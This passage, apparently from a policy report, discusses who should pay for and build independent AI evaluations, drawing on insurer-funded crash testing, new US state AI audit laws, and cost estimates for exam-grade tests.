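Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US non-profit that runs one of the most successful independent testing programmes. It crashes cars and publishes the ratings for free. In 2015, it completed an expansion of its Virginia test centre that cost $30 million, about as much as exam-grade AI tests in 20 fields would cost.

Insurers do well on all four questions. They have money, they don't make cars, and they have supported the institute since 1959. Safer cars also save them money on injury claims, so insurers recover some of what they spend even though everyone can read the ratings.

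They also learn what happens after the test, and the institute has compared its ratings with real crashes. Drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal crash tests were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Careful drivers may choose safer cars, so the cars' design may not explain the whole difference. Even so, few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence linking their scores to real-world outcomes.

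Insurers of hospitals and AI developers could take on a similar role if bad advice led to claims they had to pay. Tech Policy Press suggests that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. It also recognises that the most severe AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could affect many policyholders at once, and that insurers will have little incentive unless the law makes someone liable for the harm.

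Malpractice claims are also a poorer source of data than car crash reports. A crash report identifies the car, while a malpractice claim can take years and may not record which AI system the doctor used, let alone which version. Hospitals could start recording the system and version now, at little cost, so that insurers and researchers could later compare test scores with claims. Until that happens, insurers are unlikely to pay for a large share of AI testing.

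### What the new audit laws pay for

Laws can create demand for evaluators by requiring companies to hire them. Fortune (2026) makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would license outside experts to check whether developers' safety frameworks work.

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The audit must cover "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The main requirement is to publish a safety framework describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer pays for the audit, which is fair, but it also chooses the auditor.

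Illinois may struggle to find enough auditors. Bramwell (2026) notes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

California is defining the profession first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to assess them.

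SB 813 does not require anyone to hire the verifiers that California will certify. The software industry group BSA, which opposed the bill, welcomed amendments in August that made this clear. Verifiers therefore have no guaranteed work, although developers may use them to satisfy the Illinois law or reassure customers.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says auditors will pay annual fees into a fund to administer the system. They may not audit a company if they have a financial interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft extended this ban to 12 months after the audit.

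None of this money is set aside for building tests. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If a developer commits in its safety framework to testing each model for dangerous biological knowledge, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and told the right managers. The developer could pass this audit even if the test was too easy or its answer key had many mistakes.

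The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which check accounts against detailed rules that someone else has written. Under a 2002 US law, listed companies pay an annual fee to support the board responsible for those rules, separately from their own auditors' fees. The Transparency Coalition describes NIST's voluntary risk framework as the only generally recognised one for AI, and that framework is much less specific than an accounting rule.

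Legislators could copy the accounting fee by charging large AI developers to pay for building and maintaining tests, regardless of who audits the developers. They could also require auditors to check whether a test has evidence of validity. That would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but each might still build its own, so the fee would do more to produce a shared test. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, so the state still has time to include both ideas.

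### Who should build the tests

Whoever pays for a test doesn't have to build it. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements: a government institute builds the test, the institute works with hired experts, an outside organisation builds it with a grant, or a developer builds it. They choose between these arrangements by asking who can do the work, and then which of those candidates is most suitable.

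An organization's ability to build a test depends on its expertise in the subject and in testing methods, its access to secret information and the model, and its money. Its suitability for the job depends on how fast it can work, whether its interests match the public's, and how easily outsiders can check the finished test. A conflict of interest is less serious if a public body could quickly tell that the test didn't work.

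Thurnherr and colleagues favour having a government institute build tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information and deep access to the model. They recommend grants to several outside groups for tests of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge, and possibly a requirement that developers build such tests in a way that lets others verify their quality.

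The 500-item medical test is closer to the second example. It requires doctors and testing specialists but no classified information. Its builders could write the items without access to any particular model, and reviewers could check the answers. A grant to an outside organisation therefore suits it best. A developer could also build the test, but it would know the items and could choose topics that suit its model.

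A government institute would still have to specify the test, choose the builder and check the result. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that grants give the funder less control over quality. Before making the final payment, the institute could pay a second group to recheck a random sample of items. This check would have exposed MedCalc-Bench's bad labels early.

### Matching payers to stages

The estimates below are for 20 professional fields unless the table says otherwise.

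| Stage | Estimated cost | Who should pay | Who should control the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exam-grade tests | $31 million | Taxpayers | Outside builders that a public institute selects and checks |
| Upkeep | $9.8 million a year | Large developers, through a compulsory fee | The same institute and builders |
| Running the tests | Up to $147,000 per model | The developer of the model, at a fixed price | Evaluators that a clearinghouse assigns |
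| Outcome study of one product | $3 million to $16 million | The developer that wants to sell it for high-stakes use | Independent researchers |
| Ten outcome studies to validate one test | $30 million to $160 million | Public research funders, with some money from the developer fee | Independent researchers, using hospitals' and insurers' data |

Taxpayers should pay to build the tests because the cost is small, the benefits are widely shared, and the tests should exist before a law depends on them. Waiting for developers to agree to pool their money could take longer than writing the test items. Once the tests exist, a compulsory fee on developers would give the test builders a steadier income than grants or annual government budgets. Developers would probably pass some of the fee on to hospitals and other customers, who also benefit from the tests.

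Running a test is the stage most like a licensing exam, where each candidate pays a fee. A developer should pay the same fee whether its model passes or fails, and should not choose the evaluator. Hospitals would still pay for checks of their own records and staff.

The cost of outcome studies is harder to allocate because each study produces two types of knowledge. A trial of one AI system shows whether the product helps patients, so its developer should pay, as drug companies do. The trial also provides one data point on whether the test predicts harm, which benefits everyone. Public funders could pay the extra cost of collecting comparable data across trials and require developers to share their results. Without that requirement, researchers could spend years negotiating for records, as the bone density team did.

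Requiring a $16 million trial for every product would drive out small developers and could delay useful tools. A regulator could limit the requirement to uses where a mistake could cause serious harm and accept one trial for several similar systems. Public money would be more appropriate for a cheap or free system that no company expects to profit from, such as a clinic tool in a language with few speakers.

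Donors are best placed to try this arrangement before any government adopts it. For about $1.5 million, a foundation could fund one exam-grade medical test and have an outside body assign the evaluators. The foundation could also ask a few developers to pay a fixed price for each run. If they refused, legislators would have a good reason to make the fee compulsory.
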